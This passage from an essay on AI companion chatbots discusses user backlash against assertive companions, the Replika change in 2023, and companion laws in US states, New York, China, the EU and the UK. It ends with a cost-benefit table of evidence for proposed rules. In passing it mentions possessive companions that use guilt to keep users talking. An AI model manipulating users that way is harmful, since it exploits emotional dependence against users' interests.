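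A companion could instead step out of character when it is unsure and ask whether the user wants to continue the story. A novelist could confirm in one sentence and carry on. A user who wants to degrade the character could also say yes, but the question would make clear that the submissive partner is a role. The companion could save timeouts for abuse outside the fiction, such as insults about its mistakes. Another experiment could test whether users learn less from abuse that they have labelled as fiction.

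### Backlash and users who leave

Lima and Morisseau expect assertive chatbots to provoke reactance, the urge to restore one's freedom when someone seems to be restricting it. A man whose chatbot lectures him about a sexist insult may repeat it to show that he can. They cite a study of 1,486 Chinese students in which both men and women reacted badly to overtly positive portrayals of gender and found them patronising, but this is only indirect evidence about chatbots. In Li and colleagues' test, a brief objection did not noticeably increase repeat offences, although a long lecture, or an objection from a companion the user loves, might have a different effect.

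A second objection is that by making a female-voiced assistant denounce sexist abuse, a company implies that insulting a machine resembles harassing a woman. Lima and Morisseau give the example of Miquela, a computer-generated influencer whose creators released a video in 2019 in which "she" described being sexually harassed. Many people were disturbed and felt that the video exploited real women's suffering. A companion can avoid this by objecting to abuse without presenting itself as a woman or a victim.

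They also suspect that assertive chatbots let technology companies look feminist with little effort. In a 2023 survey by the Fawcett Society, a British charity for women's rights, 72% of women in technology jobs had experienced sexism at work. This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a substitute for fixing a workplace. It has little bearing on whether a companion should object to abuse, since a company could fix its workplace and also build a companion that objects.

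Users may also be attached to the companion a company wants to change. In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, abruptly removed erotic role-play. Days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Many users said their companions had become cold or seemed like different people, and moderators of a Replika forum posted details of suicide prevention services. Some users moved to other apps. In March, Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February.

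The episode is better evidence about sudden changes than about limits on abuse. Most of the upset users had lost affectionate or sexual conversations without warning. Still, a user might experience a similar loss if his submissive companion suddenly began to refuse him, even if he had never abused it. Companies could introduce limits for new users first and explain them before those users get attached. Existing users should get notice and be able to keep their shared history with the companion.

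Stricter limits on mainstream apps may also drive the most hostile users to sites such as Chub AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a new limit halves the harm among abusive users who stay, while those who leave switch to a product that increases the harm by half. The limit then reduces total harm only if fewer than half of the abusive users leave. A company can't judge a limit by its remaining users, because abuse on the app will fall if the worst users leave, even if nobody's behaviour improves.

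### What companion laws require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. All of the laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most add protections for minors, and several stop chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. None of these common requirements addresses companions that obey every order or accept every insult.

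California's SB 243 is typical. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break (California Legislature, *CA SB243*). The company must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). In September 2026, California passed another law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits.

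New York's first companion law, passed in 2025, dealt with suicide and disclosure. Its second, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), goes much further. From 1 January 2027, it bars companies from providing 12 features to under-18s, including "flattery or sycophancy" and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. It covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

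The ban on flattery is the part of the law most relevant to always-compliant companions. If a teenager insults a companion and it tells him he has every right to be angry, that reply might well break the law. But the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, and a companion could accept abuse in silence without flattering the user. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said that the broad wording makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

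The law could make it harder for a companion to object to abuse. It prohibits outputs that suggest the chatbot has human emotions, as well as outputs the chatbot presents as personal opinions or emotional appeals. So a companion could not tell a 15-year-old that an insult had hurt it, and a company's lawyers might worry about "I don't like being spoken to that way". A neutral warning that the companion will end the conversation if the insults continue would probably be safer.

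In New York, companies can still offer adults flattering companions, but only after checking their age by some means other than asking them. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, objected that an earlier version of the bill would effectively require age checks for everyone. Some companies may instead remove flattery for all users, and a law about children would then change how chatbots treat adults.

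China has come closest to regulating how AI compliance affects other people. Its rules on humanlike AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, prohibit "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency and damaging users' real relationships, as translated in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The law firm lists these as a single item, so it is unclear whether excessive catering alone is a violation or must also damage a relationship. If regulators have to prove damage, they will have the same difficulty as researchers in separating carryover from selection.

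The Chinese rules also ban virtual partners for minors, and require companies to let any user leave easily and to stop the conversation promptly when asked. The exit requirement addresses possessive companions that use guilt to keep people talking. The law firm's summary mentions no rule that requires a companion to object to abuse or allows it to leave. The fine for serious violations, or for refusing to correct a problem, is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000), and it can double if someone's life or health is harmed. Authorities can also shut down the service, which would matter more to a large company than the fine.

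The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI that causes significant harm and requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. But a companion that simply gives in to its user isn't obviously manipulative. Knox and colleagues are unsure which of the Act's risk categories companions fit. Regulators might treat them as high-risk emotion-recognition systems, but that category seems aimed mainly at systems that classify people by their faces or other biometric data. Otherwise, the lighter rules for general-purpose models might apply.

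Bills in the US Congress focus on children. The House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026 (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, including measures on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Other Senate bills would address emotional dependence or prohibit romantic conversations with children. At the end of October, Levy said Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

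British campaigners want to go further. McGlynn and colleagues support extending the Online Safety Act to all chatbots, and propose a new crime of deploying a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. They compare it to crimes such as dangerous driving and selling unsafe food. They also want an urgent review of the criminal law on role-play that simulates rape, incest or child abuse, which they think existing obscenity and communications offences might already cover. The review comes closest to making a chatbot's tolerance of abuse a legal matter. However, dangerous driving is known to kill people, while nobody has measured whether abusive role-play with an adult character leads users to abuse anyone.

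Existing American law offers little help to a woman whose boyfriend treats her worse after using a companion AI. Knox and colleagues explain that people who sued video game and social media companies mostly failed. The companies successfully argued that the users already had harmful tendencies, or that nobody could have foreseen a crime or suicide. A companion AI company could also use the first argument, which is selection, as a defence unless the woman had good evidence of carryover.

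### How much evidence each rule needs

A rule needs less evidence when its burden is small relative to its possible benefit. Let p be the probability that a rule works, B its benefit if it does, and C the burden it imposes either way. The rule is worth adopting if pB > C, or p > C/B. With invented numbers, a small change to a companion's default replies might have a burden of 1 and a possible benefit of 20, so it would be worth adopting if its chance of working were more than 5%. A ban with a burden of 30 and a possible benefit of 40 would need a chance of more than 75%.

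Courts and legislators can't rely on this calculation alone, because they must also consider rights. The Supreme Court has held that video games are protected speech, and an American company would certainly argue that its companion's replies are too, although a court might disagree. The company can change its own product without facing this obstacle.

| Rule | Evidence it needs | Current evidence |
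|---|---|---|
| A company makes its default companion less servile | A plausible mechanism and no sign of serious harm to users | Enough for a trial, though not for claims that it works |
| Companies report how often users abuse companions and how the companions respond | A good reason to want the figures | Enough, if the reports protect users' privacy |
| Companies tell users that a companion is artificial | Some risk that users will be deceived | Enough, although its effect on carryover is unknown |
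| Minors can't have romantic or sexual companions | Signs of harm, given that minors are still learning about relationships | Some evidence of unwanted sexual behaviour by companions, but none on abuse tolerance |
| A law makes companions object to abuse by adults | Trials in which objections improve how users treat people | Not enough |
| A law bans submissive companions for adults or punishes their users | Repeated evidence of serious harm to other people | Not enough |

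Even the limits for minors have critics. Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic" in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Ambrose expects age verification and blanket bans to work badly, and prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. By that standard, lawmakers could act now on sexual messages to children, but would need evidence of harm before acting on companions that tolerate abuse from users.

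Waiting for evidence makes less sense if nobody is collecting it. Knox and colleagues recommend that companies run controlled evaluations and publish the results, including negative ones. A company that wanted to introduce limits could randomly assign new users to its existing companion, to one that objects to abuse, or to one that objects and also imposes timeouts. It would also need to follow users who left the app, since they may be the people the limits were meant for.
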